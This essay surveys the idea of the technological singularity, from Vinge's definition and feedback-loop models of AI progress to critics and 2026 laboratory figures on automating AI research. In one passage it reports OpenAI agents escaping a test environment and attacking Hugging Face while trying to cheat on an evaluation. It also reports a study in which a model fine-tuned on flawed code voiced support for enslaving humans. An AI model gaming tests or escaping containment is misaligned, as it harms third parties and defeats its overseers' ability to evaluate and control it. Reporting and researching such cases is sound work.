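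Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would accelerate if the number of people, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. Their model has two feedback loops. In one, existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, which lets it find better algorithms. They measure each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength. If the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1, growth accelerates; at exactly 1 it is exponential, and below 1 it slows. This total corresponds to p, with algorithmic efficiency in place of intelligence.

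To connect the model with data, they rearranged the condition into three factors:

return to research × research gained per step in capability × capability gained per step in efficiency > 1

They estimated the outer two:

- *Return to research* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
- *Capability gained* comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points whenever the computing power used in training grows 2.7 times. The researchers assume that better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in computing power.

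The condition is then 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x must be more than about 0.15. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if a model one point higher on the index raised the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 per cent.

The index rises logarithmically with computing power, as in Murphy's Counterpoint, so a tenfold increase in computing power adds about 15 points from any starting point. A runaway is still possible, because each extra point might increase research by a fixed percentage, and a fixed percentage compounds. The value of x specifies how much an extra unit of software effectiveness is worth, which Vinge's rule left open.

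To estimate x roughly, the researchers used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. They compared this with early 2025, when the evidence for any speed-up was inconclusive and the best model scored 16 points lower. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point brought a productivity gain of around 9 per cent. The researchers therefore concluded that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, although the feedback seemed to be getting stronger.

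The researchers themselves say the fourfold figure is probably too high, and faster engineering doesn't speed up all of research. Both problems make the true feedback weaker than 9 per cent a point. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period. If all the improvement had come in the last eight of the sixteen points, the recent gain would be 19 per cent a point, well above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and research inputs still triple, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and even the average gain would exceed it. Research inputs have probably grown faster than threefold a year recently, which would raise the threshold. The two researchers who wrote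 for METR call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

Several bottlenecks could stop an acceleration after it began. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that part came to need no computing power, training would still need half as much as before. Some improvements may also work only on larger machines. In an extreme version of this idea, Cunningham and colleagues set capability equal to min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. If T stops growing, raising A above T has no effect. Researchers still don't know how far extra thinking can replace experiments, because a 2025 study of spending by AI companies was inconclusive.

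The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become extremely good at tasks with a quick, clear test, such as making code run faster, while improving slowly at work that is harder to score. Runaway improvement in algorithm design alone would not meet Vinge's definition.

Income creates another feedback loop, because more capable AI earns more money, which its owners can spend on chips and data. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the outcome as a contest between diminishing returns and self-improvement, and notes that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. In the fuller model by Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of these loops add together. The research loop's strength is about 0.56 on the rough figures above, so the income loop would have to add at least 0.44 to bring the total to 1. Nobody has measured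 whether it does, and loops that depend on building data centres are likely to be slower.

Forecasters in 2025 thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. In a pilot study for METR that August, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the yearly growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, gave 8 per cent.

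### What hard and soft takeoffs require

Accelerating self-improvement can produce a soft or a hard takeoff, depending on where human ability lies on the curve. With p = 2 and k = 0.1, intelligence takes nine years to grow from I = 1 to I = 10, about eleven months more to reach 100, and another 33 days to reach 1,000. If the machine matches humans at I = 1, people have most of a decade to see what is happening. If it matches them only at I = 100, they have about five weeks before the equation breaks down.

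A hard takeoff needs very fast growth from around the human level, with a long way to go before any ceiling, but the growth rate doesn't have to rise. If intelligence doubled every day, it would grow a thousandfold in ten days. The gains would have to come mainly from software on existing machines, and from tests that finish in minutes or hours. In 1998 Yudkowsky expected all these conditions to hold. In one of the posts by Finney and colleagues, he predicted that the singularity would come between one hour and one year after the first machine with greater than human scientific ability.

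A takeoff could be soft if improvements get harder about as fast as the machines get better, if progress depends on factories and long experiments, or if people slow it down themselves. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Even growth that slows can eventually produce superhuman minds. With k = 0.1, intelligence reaches a hundred times its starting level after 46 years if p = 1, and after 180 years if p = 0.5. Both cases would meet Vinge's definition without a runaway.

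## How later writers adopted, narrowed or rejected the idea

Enthusiasts adopted Vinge's word "singularity" in the 1990s. Within twenty years, people were using it for several different predictions and for a training company, and many critics had come to see belief in the singularity as a religion. Few of the researchers who now study feedback in AI research use the word for its possible outcome.

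### From the mailing list to Singularity University

Some early fans set a date for the singularity. In *Excerpts from The Spike* (2001), the Australian writer Damien Broderick describes a talk in February 1995 at which Vinge told a San Diego computing society that some fans had formed a "2014 Club", whose date was 13 May 2014. By 1999, according to Brand, some enthusiasts had settled on about 2035 for what they called the "techno-rapture". Other people were already tired of the word by 1994, when a magazine piece quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction described enthusiasm for the singularity as an illness whose victims find microelectronics boring because it is doomed.

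Eliezer Yudkowsky was among the most committed of the Extropians. He told Hanson's 1998 symposium that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity, and he had T-shirts giving 2005 as the target date. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to help bring about the Singularity. He soon concluded that intelligence alone would not make a superhuman machine good, and the institute turned to the problem of making one safe. In 2025 he still expected superhuman machines to be possible, but he no longer thought people should welcome them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he and Nate Soares published that year, calls for a worldwide halt to their development.

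Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the word to a much larger public. Three years later Kurzweil, an inventor, and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University at a NASA research park in California. It is not an accredited university, and it became known for short courses on fast-improving technologies for executives and entrepreneurs. In 2012 it took over the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had run since 2006. The institute then dropped "Singularity" from its own name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, although it was more concerned with superhuman minds than Singularity University, a business that taught many other subjects.

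The meaning of "singularity" loosened as the word spread. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) defines it as a break with history that comes from "tying our intelligence and consciousness to machines". That definition omits Vinge's only requirement, greater-than-human intelligence. In the same year, a writer in the *New Yorker* credited the term to Kurzweil.

### Sandberg's three meanings and Broderick's Spike

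Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher and Extropian, had found three meanings of "singularity" by 1998. In a *transcension*, people become more than human, and unknowable, through augmentation or uploading. At the *inflexion point*, technology advances faster than it has before or will again. The *prediction horizon* is the date beyond which an observer can no longer make useful forecasts. Vinge replied that the horizon was part of what he had meant, and that he used "singularity" for only one form of progress.

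The inflexion point comes from the S-shaped logistic curve,

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K),

where r sets the early growth rate and K is the ceiling. Growth is fastest at x = K/2, so people living at that moment would see more rapid change than any earlier generation, with only as much growth still to come as had already happened. This is nearly the opposite of a runaway, and it doesn't require anyone to build a superhuman mind.

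Sandberg thought the transcension was the most dangerous of the three ideas because it was so overwhelming that it made people feel helpless. He went on collecting meanings of the singularity, and *Models of a Singularity* (Sandberg, 2011) traced the worry that machines might outpace human reasoning back to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872).

Broderick preferred to call the event "the Spike", after the shape of the curve on a graph of progress against time. In his 1997 book of that name he expected it around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2030. He gave the approach of the singularity a provisional 5 on a "bogosity" scale, on which quantum theory scored zero and the flat Earth scored 10.

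One of Broderick's examples of accelerating progress is the largest known prime number, which had 378,632 digits in September 1996 and more than two million by June 1999. He cited an estimate that there was nearly an 80 per cent chance of finding a three-million-digit prime by November 2001. That month a volunteer project found one with just over four million digits. The record had grown more than tenfold in about five years, but the next tenfold increase took until October 2024, nearly 23 years later. This slowdown, after an accurate short-range forecast, bears out Broderick's own warning that trends become less reliable the further anyone projects them.

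### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted people instead of meanings. He found three schools of thought about the singularity and gave each one a core claim, which is modest, and a strong claim. Each school kept part of Vinge's 1993 argument:

| School | Main advocates | Kept from Vinge | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil | Dates based on hardware trends | The break in human understanding |
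| Event horizon | Vinge | Superhuman minds make the future radically strange | The dates and the runaway |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Greater minds create still greater minds | The dates and complete unknowability |

The core claims of accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion support one another, but their strong forms conflict. Under the core claims, technology may well accelerate, produce minds greater than ours, and then accelerate further because those minds work on it. The strong form of accelerating change holds that progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. The strong event horizon claim is that nobody can predict anything a superhuman mind will do. The strong intelligence explosion claim is that each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar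 size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. A forecaster who extends today's Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman machines, contradicts both the strong event horizon claim and the strong intelligence explosion claim.

The threshold of one in the third claim matters because below it, a chain of improvements eventually dies out. If each improvement leads to 0.9 others on average, the chain has about ten improvements in total. At 0.99, it has about a hundred. Above one, it can continue until it reaches some physical limit.

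Yudkowsky was right that the event horizon is the original meaning of the word, but the strong claim no longer fairly described Vinge's view, because by 1998 he was defending only a milder one. Vinge also fit all three schools in 1993, since he argued from hardware trends, expected a runaway and described an opaque wall across the future.

Accelerating change mattered to Vinge mainly because it could produce minds that surpass ours. In a conference address, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he supposed that computing would keep improving exponentially for decades and asked what the "killer app" would be. His answer was creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans.

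Yudkowsky excluded Sandberg's inflexion point because it was only a definition, with no argument about what would follow. This is a little harsh, since the early part of a logistic curve looks much like endless exponential growth, and the idea at least gives forecasters a reason not to assume that exponential growth will last.

### Kurzweil's smooth curve

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book, Kurzweil (2005) described the singularity as a period when technology changes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. In his account, growth rates stay finite, and only an unenhanced person would see a rupture. He expected people to keep up by merging with their machines. Vinge had predicted the end of the human era, but Kurzweil wrote that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological." He found it difficult, but not impossible, to see beyond the event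 horizon.

His central assumption is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He counts the first decade of the century as 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate, the second as 40, the third as 80, and so on. Ten decades add up to 20,460 years, hence his "twenty thousand years of progress" in one century. This calculation applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade. Letting the rate rise smoothly gives about 14,800 years.

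An exponential curve has no special point where growth takes off. Kurzweil wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable, but the position of the knee depends on the scale of the graph. The same curve drawn only up to 1900 appears to have a knee shortly before 1900.

Kurzweil therefore needed another basis for his singularity date, which the LessWrong wiki gives as 2045. He chose the time when, by his calculations, the computing power added in one year would be about a billion times that of all human brains in 2005. He expected the yearly addition to equal all those brains by the early 2030s, so using that threshold instead would have made the date more than ten years earlier. Vinge's singularity depends on the first superhuman mind and doesn't require choosing such a threshold, although nobody knows exactly how to recognise that mind.

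In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his two main predictions, human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. In a lecture at MIT in October 2025, he still expected people to connect their brains to the cloud during the 2030s, using robots the size of molecules.

Kurzweil's dates have held up better than his account of how machines would become intelligent. In 2005 he expected that within two decades scientists would understand in detail how every region of the human brain worked, and that this knowledge would help engineers build intelligent software. In October 2024 neuroscientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells, but they are nowhere near a working account of a human brain. The most capable AI systems were trained by gradient descent on huge amounts of data, and their builders understand them only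 in part. Kurzweil had treated people's understanding of their own brains as a step toward superhuman intelligence, whereas Vinge had imagined researchers who were only tweaking parameters.

Other critics distrusted the growth curves behind the prediction. Alexander Chislenko argued in Hanson's symposium that people pay most attention to whichever trend is about to peak, and that their attention had moved from population to energy use, then to space travel, and then to computing. Vinge agreed about the pattern but thought computing deserved special attention because it has a plausible connection with superhuman intelligence. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson joked that any singularity would have "frequent outages and terrible customer service". He doubted that progress was steady, and saw a few fragile victories that human stupidity and greed could easily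 undo.

### The move to "superintelligence"

In 1998 Nick Bostrom complained that the word "singularity" covered three separate ideas. He largely stopped using it in *Superintelligence* (2014), writing that it had picked up "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura". He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and used Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise to that level.

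The separate terms "superintelligence" and "intelligence explosion" made arguments easier to test. The first names a kind of mind and the second a process, so a writer can accept one and reject the other. Bostrom also distinguished speed superintelligence, which is close to Vinge's weak superhumanity, from quality superintelligence, which is close to the strong kind. His third form, collective superintelligence, more clearly covers networks and firms, which were hard to fit into Vinge's definition.

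Later writers' terms shifted attention away from Vinge's question about what people could understand. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) divides the debate into an Explosion thesis, an Unfriendliness thesis and an Inevitability thesis, none of which is about whether the future will be unknowable. The debate turned mostly to control, even though people will find it hard to control a mind whose reasons they can't follow.

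The replacements soon needed sorting as well, and Davidson and colleagues had to separate three types of intelligence explosion.

### The comparison with religion

David Brin, a novelist and friend of Vinge's, told the 1998 symposium that the singularity belonged to a long tradition of "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher state through knowledge instead of prayer. He included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics and the nuclear enthusiasm of the 1950s in that tradition, and thought such dreams often came with contempt for ordinary society. Sandberg and Hanson objected to a different religious habit, refusing to discuss what comes after the singularity.

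Science fiction writers joked about the singularity's resemblance to religion. Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) helped popularize the description of the singularity as a rapture for nerds, a reference to the Christian belief that the faithful will suddenly rise to heaven. Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross published a comic novel called *The Rapture of the Nerds* in 2012. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist John Horgan says that Yudkowsky's beliefs astonish him, and compares this to his astonishment that a leading geneticist believes in the Resurrection.

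These comparisons concern why people believe in the singularity and how they behave, and they leave open whether it will happen. Brin himself thought a singularity highly likely. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues argued in 2012 that belief in the singularity was "fideistic", meaning based on faith. A reader in the online discussion *Federov's Rapture* replied that if Bringsjord's group thought the singularity was improbable, they should just give arguments against it.

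First Things' *Singularity Watch* (2008) complains that believers choose dates early enough that they can hope to live forever. In 2012 the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested a version of this charge on 95 dated predictions about AI. They found that people did not tend to place the predicted event near the end of their own expected lives. But more than a third of the predictions put it between 15 and 25 years ahead, regardless of when people made them. This suggests that many forecasters had little evidence for their dates, though not that they were hoping for immortality.

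The best reply to the comparison with religion is that a dated forecast can be publicly proven wrong, as the 2014 Club's was by 14 May 2014. Vinge also listed signs that would count against his idea, and he did not promise salvation.

Vinge accepted part of the charge. He suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy "some kind of inner needs", and wrote that any thinker who denies having a bias is deceiving himself. He also warned about ideologies that call the same event both good and inevitable, but added that such a claim is sometimes true and that people should keep comparing events with their scenarios.

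The claim that the singularity is inevitable deserves more suspicion than the rest of the idea, because people who believe it have less reason to try to change the outcome. The contributors to a blog at The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, disagreed about whether the singularity would happen, but all denied that it was inevitable. Brand worried that even the prospect of a singularity would change behaviour by making people see haste as a virtue rather than a vice.

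Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* borrows an older sense of the word from the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who used "singular point" for a state in which a tiny push decides between very different outcomes, as with a rock balanced on a mountainside. Nobody can predict which way the rock will fall, and that is a reason to act before it moves. Vinge himself made a similar comparison with an avalanche.

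### Lanier, Stross, and Gebru and Torres

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made objections of both kinds. In *One-Half of a Manifesto* (2000), he objected to the forecast, pointing out that software was becoming slower and more bloated as hardware improved, so faster chips alone would not produce superhuman minds. This objection is much like Vinge's own Murphy's Counterpoint. In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), Lanier argued that people who believe in machine intelligence lower their own standards to make machines seem clever, a criticism that could be true even if superhuman machines arrived soon.

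Charles Stross wrote *Accelerando* (2005), one of the best-known novels about the singularity, but was tired of readers assuming that he believed in it. *Three arguments against the singularity* (Stross, 2011) discusses superhuman AI, uploading, and the idea that we live in a simulation. Only the first bears directly on Vinge's forecast. Stross thought human-level AI unlikely because human intelligence grew out of the needs of a human body, and because nobody would pay for a machine with moods and motives of its own. He expected machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". He also thought ethical worries about conscious software might lead societies to restrict the research.

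Buyers may well prefer obedient machines, but a reader replied to Stross that he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would immediately build disobedient ones. Stross's argument also has a gap, because a machine that outdid every human at intellectual work would meet Vinge's definition even if it had no ambitions and only served its owner. Such a machine might be much safer than the mind Vinge feared, but human models of the future could still fail.

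In *Stross on Singularity*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson called Stross's essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument." He pointed out that differences between AI and humans reveal little about when AI will arrive or how fast it will improve. A commenter quoted Stross's explanation that he was not convinced the singularity wouldn't happen, but was "deathly tired" of its cheerleaders.

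In his 2011 essay *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* Michael Nielsen argued that a reasonable sceptic might give human-level AI a probability of 0.2, but that 0.01 would require an insight into human thought that nobody yet has. He put the reasonable range at 0.1 to 0.9. If the singularity needs three such steps in a row, each with a probability in that range, its overall probability is between 0.1 and 73 per cent, which rules out certainty in either direction but not much else.

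The most political criticism came in April 2024, when the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They grouped singularitarianism with six related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and traced the group's ideals to twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that pursuing human-level AI concentrates power and harms people who are already disadvantaged.

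Defenders call this guilt by association, and a movement's ancestry can't show whether superhuman machines are possible. The label also groups people who want to build such machines quickly with people who want to ban them. But neither Gebru and Torres's complaint about present harms nor their engineering argument depends on the history. They argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because testers need to know what a system is for. If they are right, people have a reason not to build such a system, even if the singularity is possible.

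### Vinge's reputation

Other science fiction writers developed the idea differently from Vinge. In MacLeod's *The Stone Canal* (1996), a character quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction expects people to control the singularity one day, as they learned to control fire. Stross's *Accelerando* follows one family through the whole transition instead of leaving it out. Vinge moved closer to the present with *Rainbows End* (2006), set in 2025, in which people wear their computers and a mysterious character called Rabbit may be an AI.

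In May 2023, the computer scientist Donald Knuth said that, as far as he knew, no novelist had foreseen the stage before the singularity, when machines would be slightly intelligent and millions of people could use them freely at almost no cost (quoted in Willison, 2023). Vinge had often imagined clever automation, but usually as background. He had not depicted a long period in which the public used flawed conversational machines in everyday life.

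When Vinge died in March 2024, Brin announced the news and praised his gift for imagining plausible futures. The technology site Ars Technica called him the "father of the tech singularity" in its headline, and many tributes gave equal weight to "True Names" and its early picture of cyberspace. Language models had by then renewed debate over whether his 1993 forecast, whose range of dates ended in 2030, would come true. Leaders of AI companies have revived the word "singularity" since 2025.

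## Where AI stands against Vinge's dividing line

In 1993, Vinge expected the singularity to loom larger over human affairs "till the notion becomes a commonplace". By the summer of 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies were saying publicly that the singularity had begun. Vinge's definition requires only a mind that exceeds the best humans across intellectual work, and neither of them pointed to one.

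### What the speakers mean

In June 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His main evidence was that AI tools were already helping scientists, including AI researchers. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" but granted that it was not the same as a system updating its own code without help. Fortune (2025) read his event horizon as the point where AI begins to improve itself. On that reading, he meant self-redesign in a weak sense, because people were still doing the redesigning with better tools.

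Vinge used the image of an event horizon to say that the future beyond the singularity can't be foreseen. Altman borrowed the image but predicted with some confidence that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He also wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", along a smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. That describes an exponential curve, which has no special point and so no event horizon. Altman's account is much closer to Kurzweil's forecast than to Vinge's.

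Altman went further in July 2026, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, posted "We are in the Singularity" without saying what he meant. He was replying to a post about recent advances, including an incident that month. While trying to cheat on an evaluation, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

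Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident did not prove this. He thought that in a real singularity, AI would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. These agents were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's test is independence, which is different from intelligence, since a computer worm can spread for years without anyone's help while understanding nothing.

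*When AI builds itself* (June 2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sets a more exact threshold. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet." Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. But he was using the term for "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that he did not claim full autonomy. Part of the apparent progress over those three months is therefore a change of definition.

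A paper by more than 20 researchers, which the Brazilian magazine *Exame* covered the same month, used the length of research projects as its measure instead. Its tentative extrapolations suggested that AI could automate months-long projects by mid-2028.

### Lines for lawmakers

By November people were proposing to write such thresholds into law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement", using "full" to return to Anthropic's stricter meaning. As a first step, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later ones. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Amodei suggested a law might require 60 to 90 days.

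In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found a 14-day wait so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He supposed that a runaway might need six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, and six of 60 to 90 days total about a year to a year and a half. The true delay would be shorter, because the previous model could continue the research during each wait.

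Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI instead. Their bill draws the line where Vinge did, at what a machine can do, whereas Amodei's speed limit concerns how the machine is made. The ban would therefore cover a superhuman model that human researchers produced by themselves, which the speed limit would not, and it would leave out a modest program that rebuilt itself every night.

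### Self-redesign: the laboratories' figures

No current system builds its successor alone. The evidence is about how much of the work AI does, and most of it comes from companies measuring themselves. Anthropic gives these figures:

| Measure | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026; low single digits before February 2025 | People direct and review the work |
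| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Counts lines, not their value |
| Researchers' estimates of their own output | 4 times what they would produce without AI (median of 130 staff, March 2026) | People tend to overestimate the gain |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | Another copy of Claude judges success |
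| Speeding up the code that trains a small model | About 3 times in May 2025; about 52 times in April 2026 | Depends on how slow the starting code is |

The first figure is the most quoted, but it is among the least informative about redesign because it shows who wrote the code without showing who decided what to build. It counts only "merged" code, which has entered the company's main codebase, so it leaves out throwaway scripts. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that human review of all this code has become a bottleneck.

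In the speed test, the researchers fix the goal and the correctness checks in advance, and Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same code four times faster, so Claude is far better than people at this task. But it uses the same method as AlphaEvolve, making good guesses and testing them quickly. Claude worked in a similar way in Anthropic's example of an open-ended success. When an upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the cause, and finished in about two hours what would normally take two or three days. Claude needed some foresight to decide what to try, but much of its advantage came from running trials quickly.

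In April 2026 Anthropic let a group of Claude agents attempt a whole research project. The problem was whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The floor was the weak supervisor's own score, the ceiling was the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and the measure was

share of the gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, a score of 70 would recover half the gap between them. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method worked very well on a scaled-down problem but did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so they have not yet improved their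 successors.

Choosing research directions is harder. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model that April, beat the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of the previous November.

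These were moments when the human had chosen badly, so a model no better than the researchers should also have won more than half of them. Anthropic ran a check on 127 moments when the human's choice was already strong, and there the models won only about 20 per cent. If a share q of all moments are of the first kind, a model's overall rate of wins is roughly

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q),

which reaches one half only when q is about 0.68. On these figures, Claude would be the better guide only to researchers who go wrong more than two-thirds of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is still real progress in five months, since every model faced the same moments.

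In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Anthropic estimated that Claude led under 1 per cent of its AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August. "Led" means that Claude did the work under human supervision, and none of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic had its own models make the ratings, so more generous rating could account for some of the rise, though hardly all of it.

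That same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, rather than an intern, by March 2028.

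### What the figures do to the pace

If AI does so much of the work, progress should have sped up. Amodei believes it has, and dates the change to "roughly this summer". But Anthropic's report on the pace of AI development, also from September, found no sustained doubling of the company's pace. The same month, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that OpenAI's models had made no clear gains on the company's real research tasks.

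The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports a newer, higher estimate: in November, the evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This need not contradict the September finding, since the two may use different baselines. For example, AI might double what a laboratory achieves while the remaining problems become one and a half times as hard. The laboratory would then move twice as fast as it would without AI, but only a third faster than it used to. Hanson's old point that improvements get harder to find would explain the gap.

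Nearly doubling the pace is a large effect, but one estimate can't show whether each better model will raise the pace again, as a runaway would require.

Outsiders have also tested whether agents can do research that researchers accept. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat on one of the papers with an OpenAI model had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but the results are consistent with Anthropic's account of where agents are weak. That account is more persuasive because the company had an interest in finding less weakness.

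Anthropic argues that the weakness may not matter much, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while paradigm-changing ideas arrive years apart. This is a plausible account of the past decade, but it also means that a laboratory could automate nearly all its work and still have to wait for people to make the few decisions that set its direction.

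Claude now takes a substantial part in building its successors but does not control the process.

### Self-understanding

Self-understanding, which would let a system predict what a change to its own machinery will do, has advanced much less. Researchers have made progress on the easier tasks of reading what happens inside a network and checking whether a model's reports about itself are accurate.

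Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried the first in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a more readable stand-in for the network, in which each active part tends to match a recognisable concept, and traced how these parts affect one another as they produce an answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. Asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, as people learn to do in school. Like the shoppers' reasons for choosing their stockings, this explanation didn't match what had actually happened.

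The tracing method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and following even a short prompt could take a researcher hours.

Later that year, Lindsey looked for cases where a model does have access to its own state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), he recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added it to the network's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best settings, and almost never reported a thought when he had injected nothing. It sometimes named the concept before the injection had affected anything it wrote, so in those cases it can't have inferred the concept from its own words.

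Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how easily this access fails. He put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was a mistake. But if he had also injected the matching concept earlier in the conversation, the model tended to say it had intended the word and make up a reason for it. The model's answer evidently depended on something about its earlier state, which an outsider could falsify.

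These abilities concern single thoughts. Jan Betley and colleagues studied something closer to the effects of redesign in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They further trained a model on examples of risky choices, none of which contained words like "risk". When asked about itself afterwards, the model described itself as bold. It had some knowledge of how the training had changed it, but only after the change.

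People are also often bad at predicting what a change will do. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. About a fifth of the time, the model then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. The result surprised the researchers and many of their colleagues. A small change to the training data had altered the model's apparent values, and no theory of how networks work had predicted it.

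Researchers can predict some results of a redesign very well. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss, the error score at the end of training, from models that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But loss measures average performance on text, and two networks with the same loss can differ in what they can do and what they try to do. Researchers therefore can't predict a network's specific behavior from its loss alone.

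People and their models are redesigning AI mainly by trial and error. Anthropic warns that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. Some of its staff already find their own projects hard to follow. One said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore."

### Exceeding humans

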